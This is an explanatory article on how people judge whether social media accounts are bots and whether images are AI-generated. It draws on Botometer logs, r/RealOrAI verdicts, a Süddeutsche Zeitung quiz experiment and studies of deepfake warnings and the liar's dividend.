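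Politics, cryptocurrency, finance, giveaways and self-promotion were more common among checked accounts than in the comparison sample, while fans of sports and entertainment were much less common. This is odd if people were looking for automation, because fan accounts often post huge amounts of repetitive material under pseudonyms. Elmas thinks people may have been reacting to what an account promoted rather than to how automated it looked. But most Botometer users seem to have been English speakers, who may rarely have seen tweets from, say, Korean pop fans.

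When five or more people checked an account on the same day, its posts that day were usually retweets. These accounts had a median score of 0.67. Accounts that mostly replied had the lowest median, 0.48. Elmas suggests that when crowds check someone combative, that person is usually human. A score of 0.48 is too close to the middle to prove that, but checked accounts in general showed a similar pattern. Replies made up 41% of posts by the lowest-scoring accounts and 2% of posts by the highest-scoring.

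This clue has probably become less useful. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it was hard to automate a convincing argument with strangers, but two years later the Zurich accounts were arguing with strangers on Reddit. A classifier trained on older bots might well have scored those accounts as human.

Botometer also let users say what they thought an account was. Of 5,710 responses, 3,528 were "human", 1,285 were "bot" and 897 were "cyborg", a mixture of the two. People who answered "bot" or "cyborg" and gave a reason often cited how much the account posted, its political content or its coordination with other accounts. Most of those who answered "human" relied on knowing whose account it was. About a third said it was theirs or that they were human, 28% claimed to own it, and 27% said they knew the person behind it, with some overlap between these groups. The last group was using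 social knowledge to correct Botometer's result, but a stranger would have no way to check their claim, and a bot's operator could make it as easily as a friend could.

### When people checked

Checks by five or more people in a day averaged 21 a month until September 2021 and 75 a month from then on. The increase began about half a year before Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022, so his claims about bots can't have started it. But they seem to have caused some of the largest surges, including one in May 2022, after he said that 20% of accounts were bots. The 217 checks of his own account came on 5 August, the week his countersuit against Twitter over the number of bots was in the news.

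Musk may also have influenced whom people suspected. On 3 October 2022, he asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine. When the vote went against him, he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, groups of users checked a cluster of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president who had publicly opposed the plan. Musk's accusation may explain why users checked the account of a real and easily identifiable person, though the timing doesn't prove it.

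Public interest in bots only loosely explains when people checked accounts. They checked more accounts in periods when Google searches for "twitter bots" were more common (a correlation of 0.41), but month-to-month changes in checks and searches were unrelated.

### What happened after a check

Elmas also tested whether checked accounts later disappeared from a 1% sample of public tweets. The controls were accounts that nobody checked until at least 120 days later.

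| Days of follow-up | Checked accounts that had disappeared | Controls that had disappeared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.8% | 30.5% | 0.94 |
| 60 | 20.1% | 19.2% | 1.05 |
| 90 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 1.16 |
| 120 | 14.5% | 11.2% | 1.29 |

The percentages fall over time because a longer period gives accounts that rarely tweet more chances to appear in the sample. The ratio rises, which Elmas suggests may reflect slow enforcement by Twitter.

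This explanation has two problems. Accounts that disappeared from the sample were no more likely to be suspended in August 2026 (11.0%) than accounts that stayed in it (13.3%), and many of those that disappeared had simply stopped posting. The controls also had an advantage, because Botometer can't score an account that no longer exists. An account checked four months from now must have survived until then, while one checked today may be gone by next week. That alone could widen the gap over time, even if the people who made the checks had no insight.

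Even without these problems, the figures wouldn't show detection lag, because they are measured from the first recorded check, when somebody was already suspicious. The checked accounts were typically almost four years old by then, but we can't conclude that bots had gone unnoticed for four years. Most of the accounts may have belonged to people, some may have changed hands, and the log doesn't include any checks made before September 2020.

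The log ends when Twitter restricted outsiders' access to its data. Botometer was still handling about 520 checks a day in June 2023, but none by early July. It returned in September 2024 as an archive of past scores. Because the log ends only a few months after ChatGPT's public release, the study can't show whether people got better or worse at noticing bots as language models improved.

### "Bot" as an insult

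People who call someone a bot in public may not believe it. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled examples to identify accusations, and found just over nine million.

Until 2016, the words used most like "bot" in tweets accusing accounts of being bots included "software" and "script". People mostly accused accounts that repeatedly posted the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. From 2017, the closest words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics. Another common type was an exchange in which two users accused each other of being bots. In a sample of American users, most accusations were by people on the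 left against people on the right.

Assenmacher and colleagues then looked up the Botometer scores of 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. The scores were much lower for accounts accused from 2017 onwards. Accounts with more accusers tended to have higher scores, but the correlation fell from 0.23 before 2017 to 0.08 afterwards. The accusations may have become less accurate, but newer bots may also have been better at fooling Botometer, and the platform had already removed some accused accounts. Treating ten accusations as ten independent pieces of evidence would still have been a mistake.

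Private checks may be more honest than public accusations, since someone who queries Botometer presumably wants an answer, but the evidence for this is thin. Across all 834,749 accounts in the log, the correlation between the number of checks and the score was just 0.05. The relationship shows up mainly in the few accounts with many checks, such as the 530 accounts with at least 50 checks, which had a median score of 0.62.

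False accusations also harm the people accused. Someone who calls a political opponent a bot is saying that there is no person there to answer. If others believe it, they stop listening to a real person, and the accusation does nothing to hinder bot operators.

### Why people may overestimate the number of bots

In October 2026, the Ukrainian site Texty published *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), about 2023 research from Indiana University. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues asked participants what share of social media accounts were bots, had them sort 20 profiles into bots and people without feedback, and then asked again. The average guess rose from 31.9% to 37.8%. Twitter's own estimate at the time was 5%, Musk's was 20%, and a 2017 academic estimate was 9% to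 15%.

Yan and colleagues suggest that people generalise too readily from a few examples. Participants had just spent several minutes looking at bots, many of them hard to recognise, and may have assumed that the rest of social media was similar. But the study had no control group, so some answers may have changed just because participants were asked the same question twice.

Participants also became less confident that they could recognise bots, and their confidence after the task was not significantly related to how well they had done. Those whose confidence grew the most did slightly worse than others. Both before and after the task, participants thought bots influenced other people much more than themselves.

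The guesses may be less inflated than they look, because users see posts rather than a random selection of accounts, and bots may post much more than people do. If 5% of accounts were bots and each posted ten times as often as the average person, bots would write 50 posts for every 95 that people write, or 34% of the total. Someone who guessed 32% would then be wrong about accounts but nearly right about the posts on their screen. The study didn't measure what participants saw on social media.

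The results also fit poorly with step 5 of the trust-erosion argument, which says that wary users have less need for formal checks. After the task, the share of participants who wanted the strictest rules on bots rose from 27.1% to 38.6%. They mostly preferred laws for platforms and penalties for bot operators, which isn't the same as wanting to show identification. Still, seeing more bots made them want more protection, and only 14.5% preferred to accept bot manipulation as the "new normal".

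People can even perceive a change in bot activity that nobody has measured. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026, many social media users believed that Russian bots had fallen silent. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, promoted the story, and people reported fewer hostile replies and a more pleasant atmosphere. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that a genuine chart showed a steep fall in automated internet traffic, but that much of the supposed confirmation came from people's impressions of social media. Radauskas (2026), in *Yandex bot traffic drop isn’t a Russian bot farm collapse*, attributes the fall to a stall in web crawling, which uses software to index pages for a search engine and does not involve accounts posing as people.

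Texty quotes DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, as explaining that the story supported a comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real. If that's right, it counts against the trust-erosion argument, because readers may change their estimates of how many bots there are even when the number of bots hasn't changed.

### Why even the companies don't know

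We can't find out whether people overestimate bots by asking the platforms, because the platforms don't know how many there are either. *Fake accounts on social media* (Moore, 2023) compares what they told investors over the years. Twitter put false or spam accounts at less than 5% of its active users every year from 2013. Facebook's estimate of duplicate and false accounts rose from 7–9% in 2012 to about 16% in 2018, and was still 16% in 2020, or 448 million accounts. Both companies warned that the real number might be quite different.

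The percentages measure different things. Facebook required people to use their everyday name and have only one personal account, so a second account counted as a duplicate. Twitter allowed people to have several accounts, including automated ones. A harmless weather bot could therefore be an invalid user on Facebook and a legitimate one on Twitter. Sign-up didn't establish which accounts were legitimate, because for years most platforms asked for little more than a name and an email address, and X didn't introduce its liveness check until 2026.

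The number of fake accounts a company removes doesn't measure how many it missed. Facebook took action against 17.6 billion fake accounts in three and a half years, more than six times its number of monthly users. In May 2018, Twitter was identifying over 9.9 million potentially spammy or automated accounts a week, yet its estimate of the share of active users that were fake stayed below 5%. These figures may be compatible, because a company can delete most fakes before they count as active users.

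Musk said Twitter based its estimate on a random sample of 100 accounts. If reviewers found five fakes in one such sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Repeated samples would narrow that range, but reviewers would still have to identify the fakes correctly.

Outside researchers who use a classifier face a similar difficulty. Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of bots and labels 12% of all accounts as bots. The real share depends heavily on how often it mistakes a person for a bot:

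| People wrongly labelled as bots | Real share of bots |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 2.9% |

To know the error rate, researchers need a representative set of accounts that they have independently identified as bots or humans. Such a set is very hard to get for convincing bots.

The people giving estimates often have money at stake too. A platform looks more valuable to investors and advertisers if its users are real, while a buyer who wants a lower price benefits from claims that they aren't. On 13 May 2022, Musk tweeted that his purchase of Twitter was on hold until he had details supporting the 5% figure. In March 2026, a jury found that he had defrauded investors with this tweet and another four days later. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports that in July the judge upheld the verdict on the first tweet but cleared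 him over the second. The judge thought a jury could conclude that Musk had used bots as a pretext to get out of the deal. Musk appealed in November, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026). The case is about whether he misled investors, so even a final ruling may not establish how many accounts were fake.

Moore wants independent auditors to examine the platforms' accounts regularly, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' own figures. The auditors would need data that outsiders mostly can't access. DiResta warned in October 2026 that outsiders' access was shrinking, which makes it harder to check claims like the one about Russia's silent bots.

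## A Reddit community that judges whether images are AI-made

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI argue about whether images and videos posted by other members are real or AI-generated. Some of the posters know the answer, so members sometimes find out whether they were right, unlike most people who suspect a bot on Twitter or r/changemyview. In a May 2026 paper, Elmas, who also studied the Botometer log, analysed a year of the forum's judgements.

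The forum judges pictures and clips rather than accounts, so its error rates don't apply to bots. A reader can ask an account questions or look through its old posts, but can't do either with a picture. Still, a crowd that checks accounts faces some of the same problems. Its members may share a wrong idea of what a fake looks like, and the value of their verdict depends on how common fakes are. They also have a similar choice between looking for flaws and finding out where something came from.

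### How the forum keeps score

Members can label a post "Guess" if they already know whether the image is AI-made and want to challenge others to work it out, or "Help" if they want to find out. People give their opinions in the comments, and after 12 hours a bot adds these up and publishes the community's verdict. The bot also privately asks anyone who posts a Guess for the correct answer, and about 37% reply.

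Elmas could score only the 285 Guess posts that had both a reply and a verdict. Help posts have no authoritative answer. Elmas dropped an early version of the analysis that took answers from watermarks and original sources commenters had found, because those comments had also influenced the verdict and the items they settled were the easy ones.

The 285 items are probably harder than ordinary pictures, because a good challenge is an AI image that looks real or a real photo that looks fake. People who were more sure about their items may also have been more likely to reply to the bot.

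### A suspicious crowd

| | Community said AI | Community said real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI items | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real items | 55 | 111 | 166 |

The community was right about 206 of the 285 items, or 72.3%. Someone who called everything real would have scored 58%. Most of the community's mistakes were real items it called AI. It made this mistake with a third of the real items and missed a fifth of the AI ones. It judged 53% of the items to be AI, when 42% were.

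People on their own seem to do worse. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult pictures into real and AI-generated and were right 54% of the time. The pictures were different, so the gap between 54% and 72% is only suggestive. Within r/RealOrAI, individual comments that gave a reason were right about 66% of the time.

Pooling opinions helped less than one might expect. If three people are each right 66% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 73% of the time. On the 20 posts with exactly three reasoned comments, the majority was right 45% of the time, and in nine of the 11 failures it called a real item AI. On the 27 posts with four or more such comments, it was right 85% of the time. Both samples are small, and posts that attract more arguments may be easier to settle. Still, the three-comment result is consistent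 with commenters sharing a bias, and later commenters can read earlier comments before deciding.

Other crowds err in the opposite direction. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, paid people to judge 96 videos, with ten judgements per video. The participants rarely called an authentic video fake but missed many of the fakes. Pooling votes cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones, so it couldn't recover a fake that most participants had missed.

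Over the year, members of r/RealOrAI became more likely to call real items AI (p = 0.007), and they also tended to correctly identify more of the AI items. Both changes would occur if members became more willing to say "AI" without getting better at telling the difference. In three months of late 2025 and early 2026, average opinion on real items was almost evenly split. The paper refers in places to a decline in accuracy, but its test found no significant decline (p = 0.22).

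Better image generators might explain the growing suspicion, since people have more reason to doubt real photos when fakes can look just like them. The mix of posts may also have changed. Whatever the cause, a year of practice didn't correct the community's tendency to call real pictures AI-made.

### How far to trust a verdict

Suppose someone sees that the community has flagged a picture as AI. The chance that the flag is right depends on the base rate of AI pictures. If that rate is p, Bayes' rule gives

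chance that a flagged item is AI = 0.798p / (0.798p + 0.331(1 − p)),

where 0.798 is the share of AI items that the community flagged and 0.331 is the share of real items that it flagged. In terms of odds, a flag multiplies the odds of AI by about 2.4, just as a suspicious word multiplies the odds of spam in a filter. For 1,000 items, the results are:

| Share of items that are AI | AI items flagged | Real items flagged | Flagged items that are AI | Unflagged items that are real |
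|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 315 | 11% | 98% |
| 25% | 200 | 248 | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 399 | 166 | 71% | 77% |
| 80% | 639 | 66 | 91% | 45% |

With these error rates, if 5% of items are AI, nearly nine out of ten accusations are false. An unflagged item is 98% likely to be real, only slightly more than the 95% for an item picked at random. If half of all items are AI, most accusations are right, but almost a quarter of the items the community passes as real are AI. Accusations therefore become more reliable as AI items become more common, but passing an item as real becomes weaker evidence that it is. A flagged item is more likely to be AI than real only if at least 29% of all items are AI.

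The small sample matters less than the difficulty of the items. Plausible errors in the two rates would move the 11% to between about 9% and 15%, but people presumably flag an ordinary holiday photo much less often than a real photo chosen for looking fake. Even if the community wrongly flagged only 5% of real items, fewer than half of its flags would be right if 5% of all items were AI-made. Expert readers of AI text, who made far fewer mistakes, would have the same problem on a forum with few bots.

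Nobody seems to have a good base rate for AI-made images across the internet. For text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that almost a quarter of web pages had some AI-written text by August 2026, compared with hardly any before 2022. If images had followed the same path, the chance that an image flagged by this community was AI-made would have risen from near zero to almost half, even if members' skill had not changed. AI text was rarest on the pages best connected by links, so readers who use one base rate for everything will be too suspicious in some places and too trusting in others.

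### What people argue from

Elmas used a set of language models to classify 10,745 comments in which members explained their verdicts. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a strange hand, a blurred sign or a robotic voice. Only 3.9% traced the source, for example by finding the original post or running a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. Another 21% argued about whether the scene was plausible, and 4.4% relied on the commenter's own expertise, such as a nurse's knowledge of what a patient's vital signs should look like.

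Comments that pointed to visible flaws mostly concluded that the item was AI. Of those that mentioned anatomy, 66% did so, compared with 53% of all comments and 32% of comments that traced the source. This difference makes sense because finding a photo in a 2019 post is excellent evidence that no recent generator made it, while an odd-looking hand can belong to a real person. People who claimed expertise also mostly concluded that items were real. The community's bias is therefore what one would expect from a group that looks hard for signs of AI but seldom looks for evidence that an image is real.

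The bot wrote short summaries of some discussions, and 20.6% of the 821 summaries cited a source, compared with 3.9% of comments. Elmas calls this a 4.3-fold amplification, which counts only the increase, so the share itself is about five times as high. A summary has more chances to include a source than a single comment does because it covers a whole thread. If 3.9% of comments contain a source, about a fifth of threads with six comments will contain at least one. But by the same calculation, almost every summary would mention visible flaws, and only 69% did. The bot seems to have kept the sources and left out many of the flaws.

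This is encouraging, because one person who finds the original can settle an argument among many people guessing. But the comparison is imperfect, because nearly all the summaries concern Help posts. The rules for Guess posts forbid giving away the answer in the comments, and members may feel that looking it up spoils the game. People who wanted to know the truth might trace sources more often than 3.9% of the time.

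### Visible flaws change with the generator

Source-tracing should keep working as image generators improve, mainly because a better generator can remove the visible flaws from a fake picture but can't add it to an old newspaper archive or make other photographers' shots of the same event match it. A reverse image search for a stolen photo also works equally well however realistic AI images have become.

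Flaws haven't simply disappeared, however. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, people judging one image at a time were right 56–58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. With images made through GPT-5 in 2025, they were right 75–82% of the time, possibly because those faces looked too perfect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults were right about 85% of portraits when the AI ones dated from July 2025. They were also about equally good at recognising real and AI portraits, so the suspicion on r/RealOrAI isn't universal. (At a base rate of 5%, only about 24% of their accusations would be right.)

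Each generator has different flaws. Guo and colleagues found mismatched glasses in most of the older face generators' pictures of faces with glasses, but in none from GPT-5 or Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model. Training people on the flaws of the generator they would face raised their accuracy on GPT-5 images from 82% to 94%. General training had no clear effect on GPT-5 images, and it lowered accuracy on single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88% to 81%. Someone looking at a picture online usually doesn't know which generator might have made it, so they can't choose the right training.

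Software has a similar problem. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which gives real and fake images equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. One of them scored 61%, though it had averaged 95% on other tests. GPT-5.6-sol, a general AI model, scored 69% on this collection, compared with 93% on the portraits used by Kim and colleagues.

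Some fakes have almost no visible flaws. In one example, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Comparing the photo with the original makes the edit obvious. Surrounding text or other parts of a post can also help. Among 126 images that came with such context, GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% of the fakes when the context was included and 34% when it was cropped out. Another model, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

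### Does tracing the source work better?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, offer the most direct comparison, though they tested AI models rather than people. The task was to decide whether the scene in a picture matched the facts, whether or not AI had made the picture. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, first judged from the picture alone. It then got tools for searching the web, finding similar images and reading the pages it found, and finally some extra training in how to investigate. Its balanced accuracy on images from three recent generators was:

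| How the model judged | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 2 | Seedream 5.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the picture alone | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| With tools | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| With tools and extra training | 76% | 79% | 70% |

On the last two generators, looking at the picture was about as accurate as guessing, and searching for evidence clearly helped. The researchers had blocked fact-checking websites, so the model couldn't look up someone else's verdict. But on images collected from the web, tools alone didn't help (73%, compared with 74% without them), and training raised the score only to 77%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, improved from 76% to 78% with tools.

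Tools improved GPT-5.5's evidence more than its accuracy. It reached the right verdict and backed it with sufficient evidence in 4% of cases without tools and 50% with them. For a community, this may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy, because other people can check a link to the original photo but have to trust the commenter's judgment if the only reason given is "the lighting looks off".

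Tracing also catches deceptions that don't involve AI. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied misleading posts on X with Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and other users rate. Of the misleading images, 60% were authentic pictures with false captions and 16% were AI-generated. Someone who checks only whether an image is AI-generated will correctly conclude that most of these are real, and may then believe the false captions.

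Crowd checking is slow, and a picture can reach most of its audience while people are still looking for its source. On X, the median AI-generated image in the study got its first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned one. Once someone had written a note, raters agreed on AI images at least as often as on the others. The r/RealOrAI bot publishes its verdict after 12 hours, so neither system is much help to someone who sees a picture in its first hour.

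A new private photo may have no source to find, either. If someone posts a picture of their own kitchen, a reverse image search will return nothing, as it would for a new AI image. Yu and colleagues included fakes only when they could document how someone had made or altered them, so their collection can't show how often tracing fails. Newsrooms can do more than search, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises them to work out where a picture was taken and contact local witnesses. Those witnesses have social knowledge that examining the picture can't supply, but few people would contact a stranger's neighbours to check a photo of a kitchen.

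Generators and cameras could make sources easier to trace by attaching a record of a file's origin, such as the C2PA standard provides, or an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) finds that these help fact-checkers but that the public does not widely understand or use them. Elmas suggests that platforms automatically run a reverse image search when someone posts a picture and pin the result to the post. Readers would then get the best evidence early and with little effort, but Elmas warns that a mistaken or invented source can dominate a discussion just as easily as a correct one.

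## What a German newspaper's readers did when shown how hard fakes are to spot

Few people trace a picture's source themselves, but they can read a newspaper they trust to do it. If fakes push readers towards reputable sources, distrust may help them even when they can't identify any fakes. In early 2025, four researchers tested this on readers of the German daily Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), where one of them works as a data scientist. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) found in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that a short quiz about AI images made readers trust the news, including SZ, slightly less but visit SZ slightly more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title in July.

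### Three pairs of pictures

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited readers to take a quiz by emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of visitors to its website. The 17,199 people who took it were randomly assigned one of two versions. In the treatment group, 8,525 people saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated image, and had to say which was AI-generated. In the control group, 8,674 people saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures for SZ, but only the treatment group had to think about AI.

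The AI quiz was very hard. Readers could answer "left", "right", "both" or "none", and 28% of their answers were correct. Tossing a coin between left and right would have scored 50%. More than a third of these readers got all three pairs wrong, and about one in 40 got all three correct. The researchers wanted to show readers how difficult the task can be, so the score doesn't measure how well people spot ordinary fakes.

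Everyone then answered questions about misinformation, trust and what they would pay for a subscription. About 6,000 people had agreed to let SZ track their browsing and subscriptions, according to *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025). The researchers had registered their plan before the quiz went out. The registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists trust, interest in subscribing, and later browsing and subscriptions as the main outcomes, so the researchers didn't pick these measures after seeing the results.

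### Less trust, more visits

Concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. It couldn't have risen much further, because the average was already about 5.6. Trust fell for every outlet and platform in the survey:

| | Trust in control group (out of 3) | Change in treatment group | Change as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
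| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

A combined index of trust fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, which the 2025 paper rounds to 0.1. Whether this distrust was selective depends on the measure used. Trust in X fell by a much larger percentage than trust in SZ, but it started very low, and the falls were all similar when measured in standard deviations. Readers still trusted SZ far more than X.

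Over the next three days, the treatment group visited SZ's pages 2.5% more than the control group. Readers averaged 4.7 visits a day, so this comes to one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. The effect shrank, and after the fifth day it was no longer statistically significant. The effect came from heavy readers, while people who visited only about once every three days didn't visit more.

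The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3.5% of tracked readers had stopped subscribing, and the share who had stopped was 1.2 percentage points lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The 2025 paper gives the difference as 1.1% and describes it as a drop of about a third in the rate at which subscribers left. With around 3,000 people in each group, the difference is about 36 subscribers, and the true effect could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.1 points. The researchers estimate that the higher retention would be worth €456,000 a year to SZ.

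This difference grew from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five, which is odd because the extra visits had faded within weeks. In February 2026, a follow-up survey with a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern or trust either. Perhaps the quiz got some readers back into the habit of reading SZ just before they would have cancelled. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

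The quiz didn't change the average amount readers said they would pay for a subscription. Price reports a 3.5% rise among those who struggled most with the quiz, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would find it hard, so these readers may differ in other ways. SZ also ran the quiz itself, and some readers may have rewarded it for warning them. A government agency's quiz might have raised the same worries without sending anyone to SZ.

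### Why a less trusted source can be worth more

Campante told an interviewer that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable" (quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*). In the researchers' model, readers want accurate information, and each outlet's reports contain some error. The more the error varies, the less readers want the outlet. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of every ordinary outlet's error. A trustworthy outlet checks its material, so fakes add only αΔ to the variance of its error, where α is between 0 and 1.

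To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose SZ's error has a variance of 1 and a social media feed's has a variance of 3. A careful reader who combines the two should weight each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which gives SZ 75% of the weight. Fakes then add 2 to the feed's variance, and the effect on SZ depends on how well it checks:

| | SZ's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on SZ |
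|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| SZ doesn't check (α = 1) | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| SZ stops half the damage (α = 0.5) | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| SZ stops three quarters (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 5 | 77% |

In the last row, SZ is less reliable than before, so readers are right to trust it less. They should still rely on it more, because the feed has got worse faster. Moderately good checking isn't enough to produce this result, since SZ gains here only if α is below one third, the ratio of its original variance to the feed's. A source that was already much better than the alternatives therefore has to keep out nearly all the fakes to increase its lead.

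Unlike buyers in a market for lemons, readers in this model know which source is good. In an extension, outlets can also pay for better checking, and they generally invest more in it as misinformation increases. *Social Connectedness and the Market for Information* (Kranton and McAdams, 2022) presents a related model in which misinformation from outsiders can lead producers to make more high-quality stories, because people become choosier about what they share. However, low-quality stories dominate when people are very highly connected.

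An unknown forum account gets none of these benefits because it has no record of checking its facts, so it suffers the full Δ like every other stranger. If the model is right, fakes shift attention from strangers to established names, whether or not the strangers are real.

### What SZ's subscribers can't tell us

About half of the people who took the quiz were 60 or older, and about 94% already subscribed to SZ, so they had a trusted source to turn to. Someone who gets news mainly from TikTok may not have one, and might instead trust everything less.

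The researchers also tracked visits only to SZ, so they can't say whether worried readers spent less time on X or Instagram, the other half of the shift the model describes. The quiz was about pictures, and readers who doubt a photo can look for SZ's coverage of the same event. SZ offers no similar substitute for a commenter they suspect isn't human.

A second trial should show whether teaching readers to spot fakes has the same effect as showing them how hard it is. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the same team's registration, describes an experiment on about 150,000 SZ subscribers, up from a planned 100,000. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered recording of something that never happened. One group was emailed a link to an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, another was emailed a link to a different SZ story,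 and a third got no email. Comparing the last two groups will show how much any email from SZ increases visits. The trial finished in October 2025, but the July 2026 slides don't include its results.

### Warnings also discredit real videos

SZ's readers said they trusted the news less, but they didn't have to judge whether any particular story was true. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such judgments with videos in 2020, when political deepfakes were still rare. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each half also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never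 said.

The warning made people more suspicious of both versions of the video. On a seven-point scale, belief that the video was fake rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between the two increases isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell the versions apart.

The second experiment used a real 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share of viewers who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported abortion access by 14 percentage points, leaving viewers with a less accurate picture of his record. The effect may be weaker for people who hear about deepfakes on the news and watch a politician a week later, because the warning in the experiment appeared right above the video.

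Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed Canadians short videos about how AI tools can create political disinformation or art. Across 897 participants, the videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at separating true news from false.

This means people's threshold for suspicion changed, but their skill at telling true items from false ones did not. Suppose a reader rejects 70 of every 100 false items and 20 of every 100 true ones, and after a warning rejects 80 and 30. Her skill is the same on the standard index of discrimination. But if only 50 of the 1,000 items she sees are false, the warning leads her to reject five more fakes and 95 more true items. The Reddit community that judges images has the same problem with false positives.

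Other ways of informing people seem to avoid this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five kinds of short training, including a game and repeated practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, and they trusted real images as much as before. People may need something specific to look for, which a warning alone doesn't provide.

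### Seeing many fakes is different from hearing about them

Seeing false items affects people differently from being warned about them. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) describes two experiments in which 2,735 Americans rated headlines, with the share of false ones varied from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines said they trusted the news less, and they became more overconfident in their ability to tell true from false. But they were no better or worse at it, and they didn't rate the headlines as any less accurate on average.

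This fits poorly with step 3 of the trust-erosion argument, which says that readers give less weight to what they read once they learn that fakes are common. Readers who had noticed that five in six headlines were false should have doubted each one more. These participants became more cynical about the news in general but kept judging individual headlines as before. People can evidently distrust a platform as a whole without discounting the individual posts they read there.

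General distrust can also reduce trust in sources that did nothing wrong. *Misinformation in action*, an earlier study that combined surveys with records of people's online activity, linked exposure to fake news to lower trust in mainstream media across party lines. This link doesn't prove that the fake news caused the distrust. But in two experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media, so readers had been told which source to distrust. A quiz with three pairs of pictures doesn't identify a source to distrust, which may be why trust in SZ fell too.

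### The liar's dividend

People who want to escape blame can exploit this distrust. They gain a "liar's dividend" when the public finds it plausible that real evidence is fake. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab for Data Integrity says in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) that people can make themselves more credible by sowing doubt about real images.

Ternovski and colleagues point out that a politician could benefit from the dividend without lying, by dismissing a genuine recording with a true statement such as "deepfakes exist". They didn't test a politician's own denial, but their neutral warning persuaded about ten more viewers in every hundred that the Romney clip was fake. They also describe Donald Trump supporters who suggested in January 2021 that his election concession video was a deepfake, even though he had posted it himself.

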